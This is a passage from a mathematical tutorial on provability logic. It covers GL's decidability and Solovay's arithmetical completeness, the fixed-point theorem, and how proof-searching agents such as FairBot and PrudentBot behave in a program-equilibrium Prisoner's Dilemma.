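We can read the failed search backwards to get a derivation. At y, ¬□p and □p contradict each other, so ¬□p implies □p → p. By necessitation, axiom 2 and Löb's axiom, □¬□p therefore implies □p. This means that at x, ¬□p and □¬□p contradict each other, so together they imply q. Applying necessitation and axiom 2 again, with □¬□p → □□¬□p, gives □¬□p → □q. Sambin and Valentini designed a proof system for GL around this correspondence, and its only rule for the box is step 2 of the search in reverse.

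### How long the search takes

A countermodel may be large even though its paths are short. Each world needs at most one new world for each box that is false there, and the number of false boxes falls by at least one at each step up the tree. With three boxed subformulas, as in □¬□p → □q, a tree of 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16 worlds is always big enough. With ten, the same calculation gives 9,864,101 worlds, but no path in that tree has more than 11. A program that explores one branch at a time can discard each branch after checking it.

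For this reason, the memory the search needs grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve within a polynomial limit on memory. Deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, as it is for many other modal logics, which means that no other problem in the class is harder. Many complexity theorists think that some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time algorithm, but this has not been proved. Maggesi and Perini Brogi place a cruder procedure, which searches through whole countermodels, in EXPSPACE, where the memory needed can grow exponentially.

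These results concern the hardest formulas of each length, so we can infer little from them about a formula with three or four boxes. *A primer on provability logic*, written for researchers who study proof-searching agents, suggests that the complexity may not matter because most formulas in that work are so short, but it does not claim to know. It reports that a program that works out how two such agents treat each other was fast enough to check the examples in the paper by Barasz and colleagues.

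Closed formulas, which contain no variables, are also easier to decide in general. The Arbital page *Provability logic* notes that there is a polynomial-time algorithm for them. The formulas that determine what two modal agents do can always be rewritten as closed formulas.

### GL and Peano Arithmetic

To interpret the box in GL as provability in PA, we choose a sentence of arithmetic f(p) for each variable p. We then extend f to all formulas: f(⊥) is 0 = 1, f(A → B) is f(A) → f(B), and f(□A) is the sentence of arithmetic that expresses that PA proves f(A). Logicians call f a realization. For example, if f(p) is Goldbach's conjecture, then f(□p → p) expresses that the conjecture is true if PA proves it.

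GL is sound for arithmetic, meaning that if GL proves A, then PA proves f(A) for every realization f. This follows from the two previous sections, because PA satisfies D1 and D2, proves the internal form of Löb's theorem, and allows modus ponens.

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse, which is much harder.

**Solovay's theorem.** GL proves A if and only if PA proves f(A) for every realization f.

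GL's three axiom schemes and two rules are therefore enough to derive every formula in this language whose instances are all provable in PA. A computer can decide whether a given formula is derivable.

The *Primer* recommends working informally in PA and using completeness to transfer the result to GL, so there is no need to remember GL's axioms. For instance, suppose GL proves □A → A. Then PA proves □f(A) → f(A) for every f by soundness, so PA proves every f(A) by Löb's theorem, and GL proves A by completeness.

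A countermodel with three worlds can be used to show that PA leaves some sentences undecided. The model has a root with access to two dead ends, and p is true at one and false at the other. Both □p and □¬p are false at the root, so GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. By Solovay's theorem, there is then a sentence f(p) for which PA does not prove □f(p) ∨ □¬f(p). PA therefore proves neither f(p) nor ¬f(p), since by D1 a proof of either would give a proof of this disjunction.

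We cannot use the theorem to determine what PA proves about one particular sentence. For example, if f(p) is 1 + 1 = 2, then PA proves f(□p → p), although GL does not prove □p → p. A countermodel shows that the formula has a realization that PA does not prove, possibly only a rather artificial one.

### A function that climbs a tree

Solovay's proof constructs such a realization from a countermodel. We follow the version in Japaridze and de Jongh. If GL does not prove A, then A is false at the root of some finite tree. We number the tree's worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the root as 1, and add a new world 0 below the root that has access to all of them.

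A function h starts at world 0 and goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2, … in order. Let Lim_w be the sentence "h eventually reaches world w and stays there". If the current number codes a PA proof of ¬Lim_w, which says that h will not remain at w, and the current world has access to w, then h moves to w. Otherwise h stays at its current world.

The rule for h mentions the sentences Lim_w, which themselves mention h. A function that follows this rule exists because a program can contain a description of itself, by the same technique that gives the diagonal lemma. Each move of h depends on what PA can prove about h, just as the action of a proof-searching agent depends on what it can prove about that action. In the simplest case, the tree has only world 1, and h moves from 0 to 1 exactly when PA proves ¬Lim_1, then stays there. PA proves Lim_1 ↔ □¬Lim_1, so ¬Lim_1 is equivalent to its own unprovability,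 which makes it a Gödel sentence.

We need three facts about h, assuming that PA is sound.

- It settles somewhere. It can only climb, and the tree is finite. PA can prove this.
- It never leaves world 0. If it settled at some other world w, then it moved there because PA proved ¬Lim_w. But Lim_w would be true, so PA would have proved a false sentence.
- PA does not prove ¬Lim_w for any world w. For w = 0, ¬Lim_0 is false. For any other w, h would come across the proof while at world 0, and would move. It cannot miss its chance, because a provable sentence has infinitely many proofs.

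Thus h stays at 0 forever, and PA is unable to rule out any of the other worlds.

Suppose, contrary to fact, that h settled at a world w other than 0. PA would prove that h reached w, and it would also prove ¬Lim_w, since a proof of ¬Lim_w is what made h move there. PA would therefore prove that h settles at one of the worlds accessible from w. It could not rule out any of those worlds, because a proof of ¬Lim_u for an accessible world u would have made h leave w. So, assuming Lim_w, "provable in PA" matches "true at every world accessible from w", and we can formalize this argument in PA.

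Let f(p) be the sentence "h settles at one of the worlds in the tree where p is true". Working from the smallest parts of A up to the whole, we can show that PA proves Lim_w → f(B) if a subformula B is true at w, and Lim_w → ¬f(B) if B is false there. Since A is false at world 1, PA proves Lim_1 → ¬f(A). PA therefore does not prove f(A), because it would then also prove ¬Lim_1, which we have just excluded.

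If the tree's two dead ends are worlds 2 and 3, and p is true only at world 2, then f(p) is the sentence "h settles at world 2". That sentence is false, but PA cannot refute it.

For forty years every proof of Solovay's theorem relied on self-referential sentences of this type. Giovanni Sambin proposed it on a foundations of mathematics mailing list as an example of an important theorem with essentially one proof. Pakhomov (2017), in *Solovay Completeness without Fixed Points*, then found realizations that involve no such sentences. His example is the formula ◇v → (◇u → ◇(v ∧ u)). If it held for all sentences v and u, any two sentences that are separately consistent with PA would also be consistent with it together. Pakhomov chooses v and u so that both assert that PA is inconsistent. Sentence v adds that log*(x) is even and u adds that it is odd, where x is the smallest code of a proof of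 0 = 1 and log*(x) is roughly the number of times one can take the binary logarithm of x before the result is too small to continue. PA can refute neither v nor u, but they cannot both be true. Pakhomov's proof still depends on self-reference indirectly, because it uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and other results that depend on the diagonal lemma.

Solovay's theorem holds for many theories besides PA, provided the box refers to proofs in the theory concerned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is enough that the theory contains a modest amount of arithmetic and proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with property P", where P can be checked by a bounded search. If PA is sound, every theory PA+n qualifies. An agent that reasons in a stronger sound theory is therefore subject to the same modal laws about its own box, so GL cannot be used to distinguish such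 theories.

An unsound theory may obey additional laws. For example, PA with the false axiom □⊥ proves its own inconsistency, and its logic is GL with □⊥ added, in which every formula that begins with a box is a theorem. Saitou and Noguchi mechanized Albert Visser's general version of the theorem, which covers such theories.

### Provable principles and true ones

If PA is sound, f(□p → p) is true for every realization f, but PA proves it only for some. The principles whose instances are all provable in PA therefore differ from those whose instances are all true. GL describes the first set. Solovay also found the logic of the second, called GLS, though Japaridze and de Jongh, as well as Saitou and Noguchi, call it S. Its axioms are all the theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens. GLS can't include necessitation, because applying that rule to □⊥ → ⊥ would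 give □(□⊥ → ⊥), which leads to □⊥ by Löb's axiom, and then to ⊥.

GLS is also decidable, because provability in GLS reduces to provability in GL. GLS proves a formula A if and only if GL proves that the formulas □B → B, one for each boxed subformula □B of A, together imply A. For example, the only boxed subformula of ¬□⊥ is □⊥, so GLS proves ¬□⊥ if and only if GL proves (□⊥ → ⊥) → ¬□⊥. GL proves this implication because it is a tautology, so GLS proves ¬□⊥, although GL does not.

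A statement about what an agent does can be true without being provable, and the agent's opponent can predict only what is provable. For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove that it does. In modal terms, this defection is ¬□⊥, which is a theorem of GLS but not of GL, so we cannot apply necessitation to everything we know about a pair of agents.

### Adding quantifiers

GL cannot look inside a sentence. It can express that p is provable, but it has no way to say "for every number x, PA proves that x has property P". Provability logic with quantifiers includes such statements. One natural candidate for a law is

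∀x □P(x) → □∀x P(x),

where ∀x means "for every number x". It fails if P(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", since PA can prove each case but not the general statement. The converse, □∀x P(x) → ∀x □P(x), does hold for every P.

Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986, using ideas of Sergei Artemov, that extending the list of axioms cannot settle all such cases. The set of quantified formulas whose realizations are all provable in PA is undecidable, and no program can even list its members. PA's theorems are also undecidable, but a program can list them by going through all proofs. Deciding whether a formula belongs to the set is exactly as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts on every input. Visser and de Jonge showed in 2006 that the same thing happens for a wide range of other theories.

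Borges and Joosten found a much smaller language with quantifiers that is still decidable. It has only "and", ◇ and ∀, and they also proved arithmetical completeness for it. But it lacks negation and implication, and we need both to describe agents that respond to each other. Adding quantifiers over propositions to GL also makes it undecidable, as Shavrukov showed in 1997. The calculations for agents work because they can be written in the propositional language.

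### Proofs checked by computer

Several arguments in this section involve many small steps inside formal systems, where mistakes are easy to make. Maggesi and Perini Brogi used the proof checker HOL Light to verify the modal part, including the proof that GL is sound and complete for finite transitive frames in which no world accesses itself. They also built an automatic prover that takes a formula and returns either a checked theorem that GL proves it or the information needed to construct a countermodel. The prover is part of the standard HOL Light distribution.

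Solovay's theorem, which links GL to arithmetic, took longer to formalize. Saitou and Noguchi finished the first complete Lean 4 proof on 6 April 2025 and published their report in September 2026. They know of no earlier mechanization of the arithmetical side of provability logic. The proof contained no AI-generated code at the time, though they used AI for some later results. They have also verified Solovay's theorem about GLS and a classification, completed by Lev Beklemishev, of the logics that arise when one theory proves principles about provability in another.

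The Lean proof of a stronger, uniform version of completeness is still unfinished. Solovay's construction produces a new realization for each formula that GL does not prove, whereas in the uniform version, a single realization works for all of them.

The two projects also differ in their decision procedures. Lean requires a proof that a program terminates before accepting its definition, so Saitou and Noguchi proved termination inside Lean. However, the resulting search procedure cannot be run to prove formulas automatically. The HOL Light prover can be run, and its developers use it in practice, but the guarantee that it always stops depends on a proof done outside the computer and on the method being implemented correctly.

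## Why do self-referential definitions in GL have exactly one solution?

The Gödel sentence, Henkin's sentence and the sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem solve the modal equations p ↔ ¬□p, p ↔ □p and p ↔ (□p → q), respectively. The diagonal lemma provides a solution to each equation, but it doesn't give a simpler description of that solution or show whether two solutions to the same equation could differ in truth value. In the mid-1970s, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that if every p on the right-hand side is inside a box, all solutions are provably equivalent, and we can calculate one that involves no self-reference.

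### The theorem and its condition

A formula φ(p) is modalized in p if every occurrence of p lies inside a box. For example, ¬□p and □p → q are modalized in p, but p ∧ □p is not. We write φ(H) for the result of replacing p with H, and ⊤ for ¬⊥, which is true at every world.

**Fixed-point theorem.** If φ(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula H such that GL proves H ↔ φ(H). H does not contain p, and all its variables occur in φ(p). If GL also proves H′ ↔ φ(H′), then GL proves H ↔ H′.

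We call H a fixed point of φ(p). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem means that self-reference is not really necessary, since H has the same content as the self-referential sentence.

If p can occur outside a box, an equation may have more than one solution or none. Every formula solves p ↔ p, while p ↔ ¬p has no solution, because GL would then prove a contradiction. A single unboxed p can be enough to break uniqueness, since both ⊤ and ⊥ solve p ↔ (p ∧ □p). But some equations with an unboxed p do have exactly one solution, such as p ↔ (p ∨ ¬p), which only ⊤ solves. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes finding a necessary and sufficient condition for a unique solution as an open problem.

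### Why there is at most one solution

If φ(p) is modalized in p, its truth value at a world w depends on p only at the worlds accessible from w. The formula inside a box at w is evaluated at those worlds. A box nested inside it leads to worlds further along, which are also accessible from w by transitivity. We can therefore work out p one world at a time, starting at the dead ends. An example is p ↔ ¬□p in a model with worlds 0, 1 and 2, where all lower-numbered worlds, and no others, are accessible from each world.

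- World 0 is a dead end, so □p is true there and p is false.
- World 1 has access to world 0, where p is false. So □p is false at world 1 and p is true.
- World 2 also has access to world 0, so □p is false there too and p is true.

Each step allowed only one truth value for p. The result is that p is true everywhere except at the dead end, and ¬□⊥ is true at exactly the same worlds.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose GL proves H ↔ φ(H) and H′ ↔ φ(H′) but not H ↔ H′. By completeness, H and H′ differ at some world of a finite transitive tree. Since paths in the tree end, there is a world w where H and H′ differ although they agree at every world accessible from w. Then φ(H) and φ(H′) have the same value at w. But H ↔ φ(H) and H′ ↔ φ(H′) both hold at w, so H and H′ agree there, which is a contradiction.

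In *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic*, van Benthem compares this to the Recursion Theorem of set theory, which guarantees that a function exists and is unique if each of its values depends only on earlier ones. According to *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019), the theorem of de Jongh and Sambin also inspired Nakano's work in computer science on a modality for recursion.

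### Replacing equivalent formulas

To apply uniqueness to sentences of arithmetic, we need a version that is a theorem of GL. Proving it requires a lemma about replacing one formula by another. We write ⊡A for A ∧ □A, which is true at w if A is true at w and at every world accessible from w.

**Substitution lemma.** For all formulas A, B and F(p):

1. If GL proves A ↔ B, then GL proves F(A) ↔ F(B).
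2. GL proves ⊡(A ↔ B) → (F(A) ↔ F(B)).
3. If F(p) is modalized in p, GL proves □(A ↔ B) → (F(A) ↔ F(B)).

The value of F(p) at w depends on p only at w and the worlds accessible from w, which gives part 2. If F(p) is modalized in p, its value at w depends on p only at the accessible worlds, which gives part 3. Part 1 follows from part 2 by necessitation.

A and B can agree at w while F(A) and F(B) differ there. If GL proved (A ↔ B) → (F(A) ↔ F(B)) in general, then taking B to be ⊤ and F(p) to be □p would give A → □A, which GL does not prove.

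The stronger version of uniqueness is the following theorem of GL, for any φ(p) that is modalized in p:

⊡(p ↔ φ(p)) ∧ ⊡(r ↔ φ(r)) → (p ↔ r).

*Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (Visser and Litak, 2024) proves uniqueness for a related logic directly from Löb's principle, and the argument adapts easily to GL. Let E be the part before the main arrow and D be p ↔ r.

1. E → (□D → D). If □D holds, part 3 of the lemma gives φ(p) ↔ φ(r), and E turns this into p ↔ r.
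2. □E → □(□D → D), from line 1 by necessitation and axiom 2.
3. □E → □D, from line 2 by Löb's axiom.
4. E → □E, because □A → □□A.
5. E → D, from lines 1, 3 and 4.

Conversely, uniqueness implies Löb's theorem. Suppose GL proves □A → A, and consider the equation p ↔ (A ∨ □p), where A does not contain p. One solution is ⊤, because □⊤ is provable. Another is A, because □A implies A. If all solutions are equivalent, GL proves A ↔ ⊤ and therefore A. Visser and Litak use the same equation to recover the strong form of Löb's principle that they study.

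Uniqueness was also the first part of the theorem that de Jongh proved, working with Löb, as Smorynski (2012) recalls in *speaking of provability logic*. Sambin and Claudio Bernardi found it independently. When Smorynski heard of the result in Amsterdam, he suggested that a formula for the solution had to exist by Beth's theorem, under which anything a theory defines implicitly also has an explicit definition. De Jongh replied that nobody had proved Beth's theorem for this logic. Smorynski later did, and published the resulting non-constructive proof in 1978. De Jongh and Sambin each found a method that does produce the formula.

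### Solving an equation with one box

Suppose φ(p) has the form B(□C(p)), where B(x) does not contain p. We first replace the whole boxed part by ⊤, which gives B(⊤). Then we put B(⊤) in place of p in the original formula. The solution is

H = B(□C(B(⊤))).

To check this, let K be □C(B(⊤)), so that H is B(K). We have to show that B(K) is equivalent to B(□C(B(K))). By the substitution lemma, this follows if K is equivalent to □C(B(K)).

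- Suppose K is true at w. Since K begins with a box, it is also true at every world accessible from w. K and ⊤ agree at all those worlds, so C(B(K)) and C(B(⊤)) agree there too. K makes C(B(⊤)) true at all of them, so □C(B(K)) is true at w.
- Suppose K is false at w. Then C(B(⊤)) is false at some accessible world, and we can pick one, v, from which no further world of this kind is accessible. So K is true at v and at every world accessible from v, which means that C(B(K)) and C(B(⊤)) agree at v. Both are false there, so □C(B(K)) is false at w.

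The first half of this argument relies on the fact that a boxed formula true at a world is also true at every world accessible from it. Van Benthem reports an example of de Jongh's that shows how the result can fail without this property. Suppose p is true at a world if and only if p is false at most of the worlds accessible from it. On the chain 0, 1, 2, … we can still work out p world by world, and it is true at exactly the odd numbers. "Most" lacks the box's property, since p is false at most of the worlds accessible from 3 but not at most of those accessible from 2. Although the equation determines p, no formula built from "most" and the usual connectives is true at exactly the odd numbers.

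### Four equations and their meaning in arithmetic

The recipe solves the following equations immediately.

| Equation | B(x) | C(p) | B(⊤) | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | x | p | ⊤ | □⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬x | p | ⊥ | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | x | ¬p | ⊤ | □⊥ |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | x → q | p | q | □q → q |

The first is Henkin's equation, and its solution ⊤ agrees with Löb's answer that Henkin's sentence is provable.

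The second is the Gödel sentence. It is defined only in terms of its own unprovability, but it is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. All Gödel sentences are therefore equivalent, however we construct them. Substituting the solution into the equation gives ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, whose left-to-right direction is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

A sentence that solves the third equation is equivalent to the statement that PA refutes it. The solution, □⊥, is the negation of the solution for the Gödel sentence, although "PA refutes this sentence" and "PA does not prove this sentence" may seem similar because both are unfavourable to the sentence. If PA is sound, □⊥ is false, and PA neither proves nor refutes it.

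In the proof of Löb's theorem, ψ satisfies the fourth equation with φ in place of q. The equation's solution shows that ψ is equivalent to □φ → φ, the sentence that the theorem assumes to be provable. Substituting this sentence for ψ in line 7 of the proof, □ψ → □φ, gives □(□φ → φ) → □φ, the internal form of Löb's theorem.

The box may also contain other variables. Arbital's example is p ↔ ¬□(q → p), where p is equivalent to the claim that PA cannot derive p from q. Here B(⊤) is ⊥, so the solution is ¬□(q → ⊥), or ¬□¬q, which means that q is consistent with PA. If q is ⊤, we get the Gödel sentence again.

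### Several boxes

In general, φ(p) has the form B(□C₁(p), …, □Cₖ(p)), with k boxed parts that contain p. We can solve such an equation if we can solve equations with k − 1 boxed parts.

1. For each i from 1 to k, replace □Cᵢ(p) by ⊤ and leave the other boxes alone. Call the solution of this smaller equation Hᵢ.
2. The solution of the original equation is H = B(□C₁(H₁), …, □Cₖ(Hₖ)).

If k is 1, then H₁ is B(⊤) and we get the earlier formula.

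Van Benthem's proof that this works follows a 1990 proof by Lisa Reidhaar-Olson. In any finite model, the world-by-world calculation gives p truth values that satisfy the original equation. Let S stand for p with these values. We want to show that □Cᵢ(Hᵢ) and □Cᵢ(S) agree at every world, because H then has the same values as S.

Suppose □Cᵢ(Hᵢ) is true at w. Then it is also true at every world accessible from w, so replacing it by ⊤ makes no difference at w or any of these worlds, and Hᵢ satisfies the original equation at all of them. By uniqueness, Hᵢ agrees with S at all of them, so □Cᵢ(S) is true at w.

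Now suppose □Cᵢ(Hᵢ) is false at w. Let v be either w or a world accessible from w, chosen so that □Cᵢ(Hᵢ) is false at v but true at every world accessible from v. By the previous argument, Hᵢ agrees with S at every world accessible from v, so □Cᵢ(S) is also false at v. Then □Cᵢ(S) is false at w too, since a boxed formula that is true at w is true at every world accessible from w.

As an example, take p ↔ (□p → □¬p), so that p is equivalent to "if PA proves p, then PA also refutes p".

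- Replacing □p by ⊤ leaves p ↔ □¬p, so H₁ is □⊥.
- Replacing □¬p by ⊤ leaves p ↔ ⊤, so H₂ is ⊤.
- The solution is □H₁ → □¬H₂, which is □□⊥ → □⊥.

The contrapositive, ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥, means that if PA is consistent, then so is PA+1. If PA is sound, this is true but PA cannot prove it, because by Löb's theorem PA would then also prove □⊥.

### Systems of equations

When agents reason about each other, we get several equations at once. Suppose we have n equations pᵢ ↔ Aᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ), where each Aᵢ is modalized in all of p₁, …, pₙ. We can solve them by eliminating one unknown at a time, much as in school algebra.

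1. Solve the first equation for p₁, treating the other unknowns as if they were fixed. The solution is a formula H₁(p₂, …, pₙ).
2. Put H₁ in place of p₁ in the remaining equations, which the substitution lemma allows. This leaves n − 1 equations in n − 1 unknowns.
3. Repeat until one equation in one unknown remains. Solve it, then work backwards to find the others.

The simplest interesting system is a ↔ □b, b ↔ □a. Substituting □b for a in the second equation gives b ↔ □□b. Here B(x) is x and C(b) is □b, so the solution for b is □□⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤. Then a is equivalent to □⊤, and so also to ⊤. Therefore, if PA proves that each of two sentences is equivalent to the provability of the other, PA proves both sentences.

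The result changes if we negate one side. In the system a ↔ □b, b ↔ ¬□a, substitution gives a ↔ □¬□a, whose solution is □¬□⊤, which simplifies to □⊥. Then b is ¬□□⊥. So a is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA, and b to the consistency of PA+1. If PA is sound, a is false and b is true, but PA can prove neither b nor the negation of a.

We can sometimes solve a system even if an unknown occurs outside a box. In the system a ↔ □b, b ↔ ¬a, the second equation contains an unboxed a, but substituting □b for it gives b ↔ ¬□b. So b is the Gödel sentence, ¬□⊥, and a is □⊥. This works because b is inside a box in the formula for a. Barasz and colleagues note that if other variables were always inside boxes, they remain so after we solve for one variable. This is because the solution differs from the original formula only inside boxes.

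Elimination doesn't depend on classical logic either. *On the Provability Logic of HA* (2022) proves the theorem for systems of equations in intuitionistic GL, which lacks the law of excluded middle, by the same method of handling one variable at a time.

### Why an agent's source code adds nothing to its equation

The result so far covers only formulas of GL, but uniqueness also applies to sentences of arithmetic for which we may not start with a modal formula. One example is "program X returns C on input Y", which is about the steps of a computation.

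**Uniqueness in arithmetic.** Let φ(p) be modalized in p, and let ψ and ψ′ be any sentences of PA. If PA proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ) and ψ′ ↔ φ(ψ′), then PA proves ψ ↔ ψ′.

Barasz and colleagues derive this from the stronger version of uniqueness. By the arithmetical soundness of GL, we can substitute ψ for p and ψ′ for r, so PA proves

⊡(ψ ↔ φ(ψ)) ∧ ⊡(ψ′ ↔ φ(ψ′)) → (ψ ↔ ψ′).

PA proves both equivalences by assumption, and by D1 it also proves that they are provable. It therefore proves everything before the main arrow, and ψ ↔ ψ′ follows. The same argument works if φ contains further variables, as long as we replace them with the same sentences in both equations. It also extends to systems of equations, as *A primer on provability logic* points out.

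We can take ψ′ to be the arithmetical translation of the modal solution H. So if PA can prove from a program's source code that the program's action satisfies a modalized equation, PA also proves that the action is equivalent to H. Suppose two programmers independently write a program that returns C if and only if PA proves that it returns C, but they use different programming languages and search through the possible proofs in different orders. In both cases the sentence "the program returns C" solves p ↔ □p, so it is equivalent to ⊤, and both programs return C. Once we have the equation, we can work out the action without going back to the code. Barasz and colleagues rely on this when they calculate how two agents treat each other.

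Uniqueness applies only if PA can prove the equation; its truth is not enough. If PA is consistent, 0 = 1 is false and unprovable, so it makes p ↔ □p true, yet it is not equivalent to ⊤. Uniqueness does not apply here because PA cannot prove 0 = 1 ↔ □(0 = 1), which would amount to proving its own consistency. Similarly, a program that returns D can make an equation true, but the theorem does not apply if PA cannot derive the equation from the program's code.

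The equation must also use only the box and the logical connectives. A Rosser sentence is equivalent to the claim that for every proof of it, there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code. This resembles the equation p ↔ (□p → □¬p), but GL cannot express the comparison between codes, so the theorem doesn't cover Rosser sentences. Smorynski mentions results by David Guaspari and Robert Solovay showing that Rosser sentences need not be unique.

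## Why do two agents that each wait for proof of cooperation end up cooperating?

The programs of Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Barasz and colleagues call such a program CliqueBot.

Two copies of CliqueBot score 2 each. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against that program and leave the player with at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

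CliqueBot's weakness, as Howard's example of the extra spaces showed, is that it looks only at the text. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls it "a poor citizen" for this reason. Even two CliqueBots defect against each other if they use different numerical codes for formulas. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to make sure that each one cooperates back, and CliqueBot would still defect against any suitable partner the programmer hadn't thought of.

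### FairBot against itself

LaVictoire traces FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, to a 2010 forum post by Vladimir Slepnev. Writing FB for FairBot, we have for every opponent X

⊢ FB(X) = C ↔ □(X(FB) = C).

The definition of FairBot mentions FairBot, which the diagonal lemma allows.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to wait for the other. One might expect both to defect, because no finite proof could contain the apparent infinite regress (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*). Mutual cooperation looks equally consistent, since each FairBot would then have the proof it needs.

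Let φ be the sentence FB(FB) = C. By the definition of FairBot, ⊢ □φ → φ, so ⊢ φ by Löb's theorem.

The proof of φ starts from FairBot's source code and does not depend on the result of either program's search, so neither program has to wait for the other. Both go through the same possible proofs and eventually reach this one.

The one-line argument depends on the two players running the same program. Suppose instead that two programmers write FairBot differently, as FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be the sentence FB₁(FB₂) = C and let B be the sentence FB₂(FB₁) = C.

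1. ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A, from the two source codes.
2. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each part.
3. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ A ∧ B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Both therefore cooperate, although CliqueBot would have defected in the same situation.

Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects only if there is no such proof. PA cannot prove that a proof is absent, so no similar argument leads to defection. Exchanging the two actions reverses the result. Suppose an agent defects if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects against it, and let φ now be the statement that this agent defects against itself. Again ⊢ □φ → φ, so ⊢ φ, and two such agents defect against each other.

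### What FairBot's safety assumes

If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and if PA is sound, X does cooperate. FairBot therefore cannot be exploited. Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues point out for the version with a limited search. A player could score more than 2 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens.

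If the opponent X always halts, we can assume that PA is consistent instead of assuming that it is sound. If X halts and returns D, retracing its computation gives a proof in PA that X returns D. If PA also proved that X returns C, it would be inconsistent.

The stronger assumption is necessary when an opponent's search may run forever. Let X be an agent that ignores its input and cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. If PA is consistent, X defects against everyone. Suppose a FairBot searches for proofs in PA with the added axiom □⊥, a consistent but unsound theory. This theory proves that X cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and X exploits it.

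### FairBots with different theories

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. Suppose FB₁ uses a theory T₁ and FB₂ uses T₂, and both theories contain PA. We write □₁ and □₂ for provability in T₁ and T₂, and keep □ for PA. Then A is equivalent to □₁B, and B to □₂A.

Any proof in PA is also a proof in T₁ and in T₂, and PA proves this. PA therefore proves that □(A ∧ B) implies both □₁B and □₂A, which together imply A ∧ B. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B. Both FairBots find this proof because it is also a proof in their own theories.

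The two agents' theories may even contradict each other. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and the other uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. They still cooperate, since the proof needs neither axiom. In general, the theories must share a part to which Löb's theorem applies, and that part must be able to prove the implications between the agents' actions.

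*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) warns that cooperation through Löb's theorem is fragile, because a small difference in the strength of the agents' theories can prevent it. This is a problem for agents that also have to prove that a search fails, but not for two FairBots that both use extensions of PA.

### Should an agent exploit CooperateBot?

PA immediately proves that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates too. It scores 2, although it could have scored 3 by defecting.

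Barasz and colleagues regard cooperating with CooperateBot as a serious fault, and give the example of a common cold. Someone with a cold would prefer to stay at home and not infect anyone. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is the CooperateBot and the host "cooperates" by going out and spreading it. Hardly anyone would feel obliged to repay the virus like this. LaVictoire makes the same point about rocks. Anything in nature that does not predict an agent's actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and an agent should not make concessions to a rock because it happened not to fall on the agent.

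Barasz and colleagues argue that FairBot's cooperation with an unconditional cooperator can seem virtuous because we think of the programs as people. If a player cares what happens to the other, the payoffs should already include that concern, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

This answers the moral objection, but there is also a strategic one. A reader who replied to LaVictoire's announcement of the paper described a series of opponents that begins with CooperateBot at level 0. Each higher-level opponent simulates how the player treats the opponent one level down and copies that action. An agent that exploits CooperateBot scores 3 at level 0, but the level-1 opponent defects against it. If the agent defects whenever its opponent does, every higher-level opponent also defects, and the agent scores 1 at every level above 0. FairBot scores 2 at every level. Whether an agent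 gains by exploiting CooperateBot therefore depends on which opponents it is likely to meet.

### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit CooperateBot without losing FairBot's other advantages. It cooperates with X if and only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

We will call the second condition the DefectBot test. It excludes opponents that cooperate whatever happens to them. Since PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it, we can write the definition with the ordinary box. With PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot,

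⊢ PB(X) = C ↔ □(X(PB) = C) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → X(DB) = D).

Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. We can work out its other results by hand.

As we saw with FairBot, PA+1 proves that PA has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation, so PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

PA, and therefore PA+1, proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. If PA+1 is consistent, it cannot also prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, so CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test and PrudentBot defects against it. PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects because the consistency of PA+1 is one of PA+2's axioms.

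**Against FairBot.** Here both agents cooperate.

1. PA+1 proves FB(DB) = D, as we saw when we introduced PA+1.
2. ⊢ □(¬□⊥ → FB(DB) = D), from line 1 by D1. PA thus proves that FairBot passes the DefectBot test.
3. ⊢ PB(FB) = C ↔ □(FB(PB) = C), from line 2 and the definition of PrudentBot.
4. ⊢ FB(PB) = C ↔ □(PB(FB) = C), by the definition of FairBot.
5. Lines 3 and 4 have the same form as the equations for two FairBots, so PA proves that both agents cooperate.

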